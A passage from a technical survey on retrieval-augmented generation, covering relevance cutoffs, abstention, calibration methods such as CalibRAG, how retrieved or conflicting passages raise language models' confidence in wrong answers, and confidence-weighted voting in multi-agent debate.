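| 0.8 | 6.4% | 97.2% | 0.1% | 100.0% |

With a cutoff of 0.7, the system answered more than half of the questions it would otherwise have got right on Natural Questions, but only about one in nine on TriviaQA. An operator who changes the embedding model has to choose a new cutoff, as they would after changing a model in a cascade.

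### Dropping documents

The simplest gate removes documents that score below a cutoff. *Relevance Isn't All You Need* (2025) puts this gate inside a prompt. A language model scores each document for relevance, discards those below 3, and scores the rest on other qualities, such as authoritativeness and depth of reasoning. If no documents are left, it outputs nothing.

The effect of moving a cutoff depends on how the scores are spread. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) compares two rerankers built on Qwen2.5-7B, a standard one and one that reasons in text before scoring. Both gave about 70% of passages a score below 0.1. The standard reranker put 11.4% between 0.1 and 0.9 and 19.7% above 0.9, so raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 would cut the share of admitted passages from 31% to 20%. The reasoning reranker put 29.0% above 0.9 and almost none in between, because it gave partly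 relevant passages very high scores too. Any cutoff between 0.1 and 0.9 would admit nearly the same passages, so moving it within that range wouldn't remove the partly relevant ones.

Kim and Lee's estimator gave a score of 0.949 to a useless passage. The question asked how many strong verbs German has, and the passage explained that Germanic strong verbs fall into seven classes. It contains most of the question's words and a number, but the number refers to classes, not verbs. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) looks for this kind of error by comparing rerankers with BM25, a formula based on shared words. It takes how often a reranker's top passage is correct and subtracts how often that passage is also BM25's top passage. A negative result means that the reranker picks BM25's top passage more often than the correct one.

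A statistical guarantee on the cutoff doesn't remove these problems. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) sets a cutoff that a correct passage should pass with probability 1 − α, provided that new questions resemble those used for tuning. But a passage has to be retrieved before it can pass. Even if α is 10%, when the retriever's list lacks the right passage for a fifth of questions, that passage reaches the prompt for at most 80% of questions. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many wrong passages get through.

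### Declining to answer

A system can also refuse to answer if its best document scores too low. Kim and Lee used their estimator's highest score among the 25 passages for this decision. On separate data, they tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and chose the one with the best F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, a metric that penalises both refusing answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones.

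| Score behind the refusal | F1, Natural Questions | F1, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's cosine similarity | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| MonoT5, an existing reranker | 15.5 | 30.3 |
| Relevance estimator (large) | 41.7 | 41.0 |

MonoT5 may have done badly because of the range of thresholds searched. On Natural Questions, it caught only 10.3% of the unanswerable cases, which suggests that its best passage nearly always scored above 0.9. A threshold closer to 1 might have worked better. Using the highest score also makes the right threshold depend on the number of passages retrieved. If each irrelevant passage independently has a 2% chance of passing, at least one will pass for about 10% of questions with five passages and about 40% with 25. Retrieving more passages therefore loosens the gate even if the threshold stays the same.

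Even the best F1 looks poor, but the harm from the refusals matters more. The table below gives a rough count per 1,000 Natural Questions, calculated from Kim and Lee's published rates. It assumes that the system always fails on unanswerable questions, about one in eight of the total.

| | Cosine similarity | Relevance estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 400 | 145 |
| Right answers lost | 235 | 30 |
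| Wrong answers avoided | 165 | 115 |

About 79% of the answers that the estimator blocked would have been wrong, compared with 46% of all answers. Only about 41% of the answers blocked using cosine similarity would have been wrong, so declining questions at random would have worked about as well. The estimator's score helped avoid errors even though most of the questions it declined had an answer somewhere in their passages. Some questions were wrongly labeled unanswerable. One passage answered when the Cannes festival takes place by giving the 2017 dates, but they didn't match the reference answer word for word.

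*AB-RAG* (2026) uses a confidence estimate to decide whether to stop retrieving or to abstain. With a commercial model on TriviaQA, 57.6% of high-confidence answers matched the reference exactly, and none of the 61 low-confidence answers did. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining documents, the figures were 36.5% and zero. Most high-confidence answers on HotpotQA therefore failed to match, although the paper concludes that such answers are usually right. The results support abstaining at low confidence more strongly than trusting answers at high confidence.

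Instead of refusing, the system can ignore low-scoring documents and answer from memory, but this helps only if the answers from memory are better. When the estimator's best score was below 0.7, Kim and Lee had the largest model in the same family answer from memory. For Llama 3 8B, switching to the 70B model's memory raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.0% to 75.4%. For Llama 2 70B on Natural Questions, where memory alone was right only 31.1% of the time, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.9%.

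### Falling back to web search

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a gate with two thresholds and three outcomes. An evaluator scores each retrieved document from −1 to 1. If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, the system extracts the relevant parts of the documents and answers from them. If all documents score below the lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the relevant parts of the documents with web results.

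The developers set the thresholds separately for each dataset. For PopQA, a set of factual questions, they used 0.59 and −0.99, according to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026). The system therefore discards its documents only if every one scores within 0.01 of the bottom of the scale. If nine useless documents score −1.00 and a tenth scores −0.98, the system still mixes material from the documents with the web results. A threshold this low makes sense only if the evaluator gives most irrelevant documents almost the minimum score, so another evaluator would need different thresholds.

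The upper threshold can fail in the same way as a retrieval gate, because one irrelevant document scoring above 0.59 is enough to prevent a web search, however bad the others are. The combined outcome was added in response to errors of this general kind. In early experiments with only the other two outcomes, results depended heavily on the evaluator's accuracy, and adding the combined outcome reduced this dependence significantly. It uses web results whenever the score is unclear, which also means more searches.

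### Relevance and usefulness

Even a perfect relevance score would be an imperfect gate, because a passage can concern the subject of the question without helping the model answer correctly. The passage on classes of German verbs is relevant but useless, and a relevant passage can also be wrong. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gives the example of whether drinking water with meals affects digestion. A leading medical institution's page and a lifestyle blog can both match the question closely and give opposite answers.

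The study used 120 yes/no questions on topics prone to misinformation, with ten web pages for each from a mix of prominent and obscure sources. A language model scored the pages by one of three criteria, and the top five went into the prompt. For usefulness, the model first drafted an answer and then rated how much each page helped. For authority, it saw only the page's web address. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

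| Model | All ten pages | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 71.8% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that filtering improved every model, but filtering by relevance made four of the five worse. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The questions were also chosen to make authority matter, so the advantage of filtering by authority would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The experiment still shows that relevance alone can be a bad filter when sources disagree.

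Reranking by relevance helps a little on ordinary factual questions. When Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a standard reranker to three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Rethinking the Reranker*, average accuracy on seven question sets rose by 1.0 to 1.9 points. They also found that retrieving the right passages more often did not always produce more right answers. They then fine-tuned the generator on sets of documents from which it answered correctly only about half the time. Accuracy rose to between 34% and 41%, compared with 30% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning on retrieved documents. The method doesn't provide a better score for a gate, though, because they discard the document selector after training.

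### Calibrating relevance or predicting the answer

A common way to calibrate a score is to fit a curve that turns it into a probability, such as p = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))), with a and b chosen on labelled question-document pairs. This can make the scores right on average. But it can't fix the problem with the two Nobel questions, because any curve that rises with the score would still give the useless pages at about 0.80 a higher probability than the Lewis page at 0.62.

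The score gap between the best document and the others would separate those two cases, since it is 0.12 for the Lewis page and 0.01 for the 1940 question. However, the gap is also small when several documents contain the answer, so a gate could not rely on it alone.

Calibration can also fail to transfer to new datasets. Bacellar trained a router to predict when adding a sentence from one document to the search would help find the next document a question needs. Weighting the sentence by the router's probability raised the share of questions with the right document in the top five by 6.6 points on the training dataset, compared with 5.6 for a fixed weight. On MuSiQue, a dataset the router had not seen, the gain was 2.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the fixed weight, because the router's probabilities were too low.

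*Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) introduces CalibRAG, a system that predicts the chance of a right answer directly. For each training question, CalibRAG retrieves twenty documents. A language model writes a short text based on each document, and a second model, standing in for a user, answers the question from that text ten times. A third model marks the answers. A forecaster, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, is then trained to predict the share of right answers from only the search query, the document and a setting for how varied the simulated user's answers are.

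In use, the forecaster scores twenty retrieved documents and passes along the highest-scoring one. If that document's score is below 0.5, the system rewrites the query and searches once more. The forecaster doesn't need the answer as input, so the gate can act before the system has written one.

Jang and colleagues compared it with two rerankers on HotpotQA, treating each reranker's score as a confidence in the final answer. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

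| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder reranker | 35.0% | 0.607 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| Language model reranker | 38.5% | 0.606 | 0.248 | 0.297 |
| CalibRAG | 42.4% | 0.725 | 0.106 | 0.206 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.35, the cross-encoder's accuracy, would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, less than half the Brier score of its relevance scores. The rerankers were not trained to predict whether an answer is right, but a gate that uses their scores to decide whether to answer relies on them for that prediction. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned the cross-encoder on their own data, but they report a Brier score of 2.555 for it, which is impossible for confidences between 0 and 1, so this test can't show whether retraining a reranker would be enough.

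CalibRAG's advantage over other confidence scores is mainly calibration. Jang and colleagues also trained Llama to state its confidence as a number and used that number to rerank the documents. On WebQA, with documents from BM25, this method had an accuracy of 42.4% and an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 43.8% and 0.773 for CalibRAG. The difference in ECE was much larger, with 0.208 for the stated confidence and 0.057 for CalibRAG. With another retriever, the stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than CalibRAG. A gate with a fixed threshold would therefore benefit from CalibRAG much more than a gate that declines a fixed share of questions.

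The forecaster was also less well calibrated on medical questions, which it had not trained on. On BioASQ, its ECE was between 0.250 and 0.271, depending on the cutoff for searching again, compared with 0.060 on Natural Questions. Raising that cutoff from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy only from 35.0% to 36.5%. All these tests used language models as the users, so how people would act on the scores is untested. The forecaster also has to read all twenty documents with an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes far more compute than running a small reranker.

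## Retrieved text that raises confidence in wrong answers

Documents that pass the relevance cutoff enter the prompt and affect both the model's second answer and its confidence score. A passage that contains an answer tends to make the model more certain of that answer, whether the passage is right or wrong. In some experiments, even unrelated passages made models more certain.

### How added text narrows the answers

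A model computes its token probabilities from the whole prompt, so it is more likely to repeat a name that appears in a retrieved passage. In the earlier question about the 1930 Nobel Prize in Literature, suppose a model answering from memory gives "Sinclair Lewis" a probability of 0.60, "Upton Sinclair" 0.30 and a third name 0.10. As a rough approximation of retrieval, suppose it copies the passage's answer 80% of the time and otherwise answers from memory.

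| Passage in the prompt | Sinclair Lewis | Upton Sinclair | Third name | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| correctly names Sinclair Lewis | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| wrongly names Upton Sinclair | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Either passage lifts the top answer above a threshold of 0.8, so the wrong passage turns an uncertain right answer into a confident error. The model's memory favors the right answer, so the wrong answer scores 0.86 with the wrong passage, while the right answer scores 0.92 with the right passage. If the model copied 95% of the time, the scores would be 0.965 and 0.98, and the difference would be too small to use.

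Repeated sampling has the same problem because every sample's prompt contains the same passage. Six in ten samples would agree without a passage, and about nine in ten would agree with one, whether it is true or false. The model also states its confidence after reading a passage that supports its answer, so there is little reason to expect lower confidence when the passage is false.

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) measured the effect for seven scores based on token probabilities or agreement between samples. The researchers drew ten answers per question from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, for 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. One score roughly counts the different meanings among the ten answers, ranging from 1 if they all agree to 10 if none do. The table shows its average on PopQA with different documents in the prompt.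 BM25 and Contriever are retrievers, and the researchers chose the unrelated and right documents by hand.

| Model | None | Unrelated | BM25 | Contriever | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

For Mistral, an unrelated document made the ten answers agree as closely as the right document did. The answers might all repeat the same name from the document or all decline to answer in the same way, and this score can't distinguish the two cases. The other six scores also fell with every kind of document, for both models. The scores were often worse at separating right answers from wrong ones with retrieval than without it, except when the prompt contained the right document.

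### How uncertainty should respond to a document

Soudani and colleagues propose five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a document is added to the prompt. The examples below use the same Nobel question. The document is a correct page on Sinclair Lewis, except in the last row, where it is a page on German verbs.

| Answer before and after | Document | Uncertainty should | Example |
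|---|---|---|---|
| same | supports it | fall | Lewis, then Lewis |
| same | contradicts it | rise | Upton Sinclair, then Upton Sinclair |
| different | supports the new answer and contradicts the old | fall | Upton Sinclair, then Lewis |
| different | supports the old answer and contradicts the new | rise | Lewis, then Upton Sinclair |
| same | irrelevant | stay about the same | Lewis, then Lewis |

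The rules assume that the document is correct and that the retrieved text doesn't contradict itself. The two rules about changed answers follow from the premise that wrong answers should have higher uncertainty than right ones. The other three are based on intuition.

For Llama 2 on PopQA, average uncertainty fell in both cases where it should fall. But it also fell in both cases where it should rise, for all seven scores and three document sources tested. A score that dropped whenever the prompt contained any document would produce the same pattern.

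The researchers also counted how often four of the scores moved in the right direction on individual questions, using Contriever's documents and three datasets. When the model kept a wrong answer, uncertainty rose on only 7% to 48% of questions, depending on the score and dataset. When it switched from a right answer to a wrong one, uncertainty rose on 18% to 67%. In 9 of the 12 combinations of score and dataset, a gate that returned the more confident of the two answers, like the last gate of Xie and colleagues, would have chosen the new wrong answer more often than not.

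The rule about irrelevant documents failed in a different way. When Llama 2 gave the same answer with and without an unrelated document, uncertainty rose significantly in 15 of the 21 combinations of score and dataset. But on PopQA, the number of different meanings hardly changed for these questions (2.27 to 2.22), while the average over all questions fell from 4.25 to 2.28. Almost all of that fall must have come from questions where the unrelated document changed the answer.

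The evidence is weaker for wrong answers that the model kept. The main test put a question in this category if both answers were the same and wrong, without checking whether the document contradicted them. If the retriever had found a page that supported the mistake, the rules would require uncertainty to fall. A second version used a classifier to compare the document with the answer, and the same two rules failed. With the hand-picked right document, average uncertainty still fell for all seven scores, but none of the falls was statistically significant, probably because few answers stayed wrong.

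### False and conflicting documents

The seven scores in that study did not include stated confidence. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) tested it in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving each the top three Wikipedia passages for questions from four datasets. Average ECE ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and retriever. It was lowest on StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions (0.167 to 0.270), and highest on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining facts (0.566 to 0.760). Small models often state high confidence even without retrieved documents, so these averages don't show how much of the error retrieval caused.

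In a controlled experiment, two of the models received a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two passages that a language model had written to support a wrong answer. Adding the false passages raised ECE by a reported 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. AUROC fell by 9.1% and 16.1%, respectively. Average confidence stayed about the same despite the contradictory evidence, so the rise in ECE probably reflects lower accuracy more than higher confidence.

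Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, looked at questions that a model could already answer correctly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from TruthfulQA from memory. They then answered again with three passages, which came from Wikipedia or from a model instructed to contradict the right answer in an encyclopedic tone. The table shows how many right answers became wrong, calculated from the published rates. (The rates for Llama fit 48 questions, although the paper reports 49 right answers from memory.)

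| Passages | GPT-4o, out of 74 | Llama 3.1 8B, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| three from Wikipedia | 28 | 20 |
| two from Wikipedia, one false | 31 | 23 |
| one from Wikipedia, two false | 34 | 28 |
| three false | 42 | 27 |

For example, one model correctly estimated from memory that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Given two or three false passages, it answered 97 billion without expressing any doubt.

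Surprisingly many answers were lost with Wikipedia passages alone, but the confidence ratings may explain why. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). With three false passages, wrong answers were rated on average 1.61 points higher for GPT-4o and 1.59 points higher for Llama than with Wikipedia passages. With one false passage, the differences were 1.17 and 0.87.

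Ratings cannot exceed 2, so a difference of 1.61 means that GPT-4o's wrong answers with Wikipedia passages averaged at most 0.39, and at least 17 of those 28 answers must have been hedged. Many were probably statements that the passages didn't settle the question, which the study counted as wrong because they did not give the right fact. The Wikipedia passages therefore seem to have led the model to hedge more often than to assert something false, whereas the false passages led to assertive wrong answers.

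The ratings come from one person's judgement of tone, and a gate can't use them directly. The models were also prompted to answer from the passages and to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. Given three false passages that agreed, a model following these instructions had little reason to hedge. A deployed system with a similar prompt would have the same problem.

### Documents without the answer

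Unhelpful passages can raise confidence even when the prompt also contains the correct passage. In Liu and colleagues' controlled experiment, average stated confidence rose when they added two irrelevant passages or two on the same subject that didn't answer the question. With irrelevant passages, AUROC fell by 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.7% for the distilled Llama. With related passages, it fell by 4.6% and 10.7%.

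Earlier work had found this effect in token probabilities. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested nine models on 2,206 multiple-choice medical questions. They inserted either an explanation that supported the right answer or three explanations from other questions, rather than running a retriever. The table shows the results for two models with the documents placed before the question. The last column is a metric closely related to ECE, in percentage points.

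| Model | Documents | Accuracy | Average probability of wrong answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | none | 51.5% | 0.51 | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | supporting | 86.1% | 0.84 | 9.8 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | unrelated | 51.8% | 0.80 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 49.2% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | supporting | 89.5% | 0.56 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | unrelated | 47.3% | 0.54 | 11.9 |

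In Ozaki and colleagues' results, unrelated documents left Phi-3.5's accuracy unchanged but raised the average probability of its wrong answers from 0.51 to 0.80. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that unrelated documents rarely increase confidence and that Phi-3.5 is one of the models that can judge whether a document is relevant. A confidence gate at 0.8 would have caught most of Phi-3.5's errors when it answered from memory but missed many of them after retrieval. The same documents had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-14B.

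A model can also decline to answer if the documents are inadequate, but retrieval makes this less likely. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adding documents reduced abstentions from 84.1% to 52% of questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this fall is desirable, since some of the documents contained the answer. Whether the rest is a problem depends on what the models did when the documents did not contain it.

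Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify the documents for each question as sufficient if they supported a plausible answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. By this measure, the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need two to four steps.

With insufficient documents, the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, by using what they already knew, combining it with partial evidence or guessing. The other 38% to 65% ended in a wrong answer or an abstention, and wrong answers tended to be more common, especially on questions with several steps. Where wrong answers outnumbered abstentions, they made up at least a fifth to a third of all the questions with insufficient documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o, but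 also gave fewer right answers.

Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may increase a model's confidence and so make it less likely to abstain. This fits the other results in this section, but their experiment measured the models' answers and did not test this explanation. Even when the documents were sufficient, wrong answers outnumbered abstentions in most cases, so better retrieval alone would not remove the problem.

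### When retrieval improves calibration

Documents can also make confidence more accurate. In the medical study, supporting explanations raised Qwen2.5-14B's average probability for right answers from 0.67 to 0.84 but left the figure for wrong answers almost unchanged. The model's calibration error fell from 12.1 to 8.6 points, and to 7.0 with the explanation placed between the question and the options. The error stayed below 10 points in all three positions even with two unrelated documents added to the supporting one.

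Calibration error can also rise because a model becomes underconfident. For Qwen2.5-72B, adding a supporting explanation after the question raised accuracy from 60.5% to 93.2%, but the average probability of its chosen answers was only about 84%, so calibration error rose from 4.0 to 8.8. A gate with an old threshold would escalate correct answers unnecessarily, which costs money but doesn't let through more errors.

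In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared eight retrieval methods on eight tasks, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. They turned every task into multiple choice and measured uncertainty by the number of options in the model's set of plausible answers. As in *Conformal Cascade*, a threshold decides which options enter the set. They fitted the threshold so that about 90% of the sets would include the right answer. The table compares answering without documents to the simplest method, which retrieves once and puts the documents in the prompt.

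| Task | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Set size without | Set size with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing code changes | 21% | 76% | 4.64 | 2.46 |
| Checking scientific claims | 45% | 70% | 2.59 | 1.94 |
| Checking claims in dialogue | 47% | 72% | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| General questions (CRAG) | 55% | 68% | 2.61 | 2.29 |
| Checking health claims | 45% | 54% | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 34% | 40% | 3.48 | 3.54 |
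| Python programming | 88% | 86% | 1.66 | 1.69 |

On the first four tasks, retrieval raised accuracy and reduced uncertainty, as measured by set size. On health claims and mathematics, it raised accuracy but didn't shrink the sets. For the health claims that the model got wrong without retrieval, retrieval corrected some answers but left the average set size unchanged.

These results are weaker evidence about overconfidence than they seem. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a new threshold for each set-up, so if documents raised every score by a similar amount, the threshold would move with them and the sets would stay the same size. Smaller sets mean that the documents made the scores more informative, not that an operator could trust a score of 0.8 as it stood. To get the benefit, an operator needs a separate threshold fitted on answers given with documents.

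When Nguyen and colleagues added ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones, accuracy fell and the sets grew on code changes and dialogue claims, while Python programming was hardly affected. The larger sets are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that irrelevant passages raised stated confidence, because new thresholds were fitted. If a model becomes more confident but less accurate, the new threshold has to admit more options to keep the right answer in 90% of sets.

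Added text can mislead a model about its own confidence as well as about the facts. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues showed the model its own scores for the answer options, but swapped the highest score with a lower one. Accuracy fell and uncertainty rose with most of the retrieval methods, even though the documents and options stayed the same. Passing confidence scores in prompts can therefore change a system's answers as well as its scores.

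### Correcting the scores

Soudani and colleagues used their rules to build a correction that multiplies the uncertainty of the answer with documents by

1.20 − (0.05·E + 0.05·R₁ + 0.90·R₂)

E measures whether the answers before and after retrieval mean the same thing, and R₁ and R₂ measure how well the document supports the old and new answers. All three run from 0 to 1. The weights come from a search on 300 questions per dataset. The best version computed R₁ and R₂ with MiniCheck, a model trained to check whether a text supports a sentence.

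The multiplier is 0.20 if the document fully supports an unchanged answer and 0.30 if it supports only a new answer. It is 1.15 if the model keeps an answer that the document contradicts or abandons one that the document supports. The correction therefore depends almost entirely on whether the document supports the final answer.

With Llama 2 and Contriever, it raised AUROC by 2.7 to 9.8 points across four scores and three datasets. For semantic entropy on Natural Questions, for example, AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.759. On average, it also raised the share of questions on which uncertainty moved in the right direction in all four cases. Where uncertainty should rise, though, that share was still usually below half after the correction:

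| Case | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 34–77% | 51–89% |
| Same answer, wrong | 7–48% | 22–50% |
| Wrong answer became right | 70–94% | 74–97% |
| Right answer became wrong | 18–67% | 33–70% |

The multiplier can't exceed 1.20, which is too small to undo the effect of retrieval. On PopQA, when a right answer became wrong, the average number of different meanings fell from 2.56 to 1.41. Multiplying 1.41 by 1.15 gives only 1.62. For one score on Natural Questions, the correction made results worse for wrong answers that stayed the same, and the share fell from 48% to 37%. This can happen only if MiniCheck found support in the documents for some of the wrong answers.

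Liu and colleagues instead trained models to state their confidence more accurately, using three rules. If passages conflict, the model should take both its answer and its confidence from memory. It should ignore irrelevant passages, and answer from memory if no passage helps. The first rule covers a case that the rules of Soudani and colleagues leave out, but it is a poor choice if the passages conflict because the facts have changed. If one page names Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain and a newer one names Luis Enrique, a model with old training data would answer Tuchel.

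To make the fine-tuning data, each model answered HotpotQA questions several times with a mix of correct, false and useless passages. Each time, it judged the passages individually and then as a group before giving an answer and a confidence. The researchers kept responses that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, then chose the roughly 2,000 whose confidence best matched the outcome. The table shows ECE and AUROC on test questions with the same kinds of generated passages.

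| Model | As released | Rules in the prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to Llama 8B | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to Qwen 7B | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

Putting the rules in the prompt lowered ECE for every model but also lowered AUROC for three of the four, so a gate with a fixed escalation rate would usually have done worse. Training improved both measures for all four models, and accuracy held steady or rose for three. Training on the answers and confidence values without the judgements about passages helped much less and made the two distilled models worse. The judgements therefore seem to matter, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better judgement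 of passages may not be the only cause of the gains.

After training, all four models still had an ECE above 0.25, a level that Liu and colleagues cite as already unsatisfactory. When Contriever retrieved the passages from Wikipedia, ECE after training ranged from 0.193 to 0.415. The distilled Llama model's AUROC was 0.684 before training and 0.685 after, so its ranking of answers had not improved. All of the tested models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

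For rented models, Joren and colleagues suggest combining the model's confidence with a separate judgement of whether the documents are sufficient. A smaller model judges this from the question and documents alone, so the answer can't influence it. A logistic regression on the two signals predicts errors, and the system abstains when the predicted risk of error exceeds a chosen level. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were right by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though the gain depended on the dataset. For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, where only 18.4% of its answers were right, the regression gave the sufficiency signal no weight.

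A system that relied on the sufficiency judgement alone would discard the 35% to 62% of answers that were right despite insufficient documents. Joren and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

False documents remain a problem for these methods. A false page that clearly answers the question counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, and Soudani and colleagues' correction would cut the uncertainty of an answer copied from it by at least 70%. Liu and colleagues' training method helps only if another passage contradicts the false one or the model recognises the page as useless. CalibRAG, which is trained on whether answers are correct, could in principle give low scores to kinds of documents that often mislead, but only if its training data included them. Filtering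 by source, which worked well for Yao and colleagues on misinformation-prone questions, acts before the false page can affect the answer or its confidence.

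## Overconfidence passed between language model agents

A language model can become more confident in a wrong answer after reading another model's answer, just as it can after reading a retrieved page. In some systems, several language models, or agents, answer the same question and read one another's answers before the system returns a final answer. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, even when the agents cooperate.

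In one round, each agent first answers alone, giving its reasons, an answer and a confidence score. Each agent then sees what the others wrote and answers again, keeping or changing its answer and giving a new confidence score. Finally, the system combines the revised answers into one, often by majority vote. Many systems repeat the exchange once or twice before this last step. Lin and Hooi (2025) tested ConfMAD with pairs of models in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. Instead of taking a vote, ConfMAD returns the answer of the agent with the highest confidence.

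A wrong confidence score can change other agents' answers during the discussion and give one agent too much weight in the final step.

### One overconfident agent against two correct ones

A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence scores for each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. *MARGIN* (2026) uses this rule. Some methods instead add up the log-odds, log(c/(1−c)) for a confidence c, and ConfMAD uses only the highest score.

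Suppose three agents are asked who won the 1930 Nobel Prize in Literature. Two say "Sinclair Lewis", which is right, and the third says "Upton Sinclair". The table shows the outcome for two sets of confidences.

| Rule | Lewis 0.50 and 0.45, Upton 0.98 | Lewis 0.90 and 0.90, Upton 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Lewis, 2 to 1 | Lewis, 2 to 1 |
| Sum of confidences | Upton, 0.98 to 0.95 | Lewis, 1.80 to 0.99 |
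| Sum of log-odds | Upton, 3.89 to −0.20 | Upton, 4.60 to 4.39 |
| Highest confidence | Upton | Upton |

When a system adds up agents' confidences, each agent can contribute at most 1, so one agent can outvote two others only if their confidences sum to less than 1. Log-odds have no upper limit, so if the system adds those instead, one agent at 0.999 outweighs three at 0.90.

*MARGIN* multiplies each score by a correction factor before the vote. If the third agent had been right on only 60% of the answers it scored at about 0.98, its corrected weight would be about 0.60 and Lewis would win the first vote by 0.95 to 0.60. The correction can't help when two of the three agents share the same wrong answer, and the theorem behind *MARGIN* doesn't cover correlated errors.

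Weighting votes by stated confidence can still be more accurate than taking a majority vote. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answered each prompt 16 times on eight classification tasks, and weighting improved accuracy. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), weighting raised accuracy by 1.5 or 0.4 points or lowered it by 0.8, depending on the training method. The drop came with a method that left the model with only a few distinct confidence values.

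Both experiments drew all their votes from one model. If that model overstates every score by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the result of the vote doesn't change. This doesn't hold for votes from different models, because 0.98 from one model may mean the same as 0.80 from another.

### Confidence that rises during a debate

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether models lower their confidence when they meet opposition. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions, each with an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, both sides privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Prasad and Nguyen then ran three versions of the 60 debates with the same model on both sides.

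| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% of debates |
| Same model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Same model, told its chance is 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Same model, estimates visible to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Only one side wins each debate, so calibrated estimates of the chance of winning would average 50% across the two sides. The models' estimates were already 23 points too high before they saw any opposing argument, and the gap grew to 33 points. Showing each side the other's estimates made almost no difference. Telling a model the true odds reduced overconfidence the most, although its estimate still rose by 7 points.

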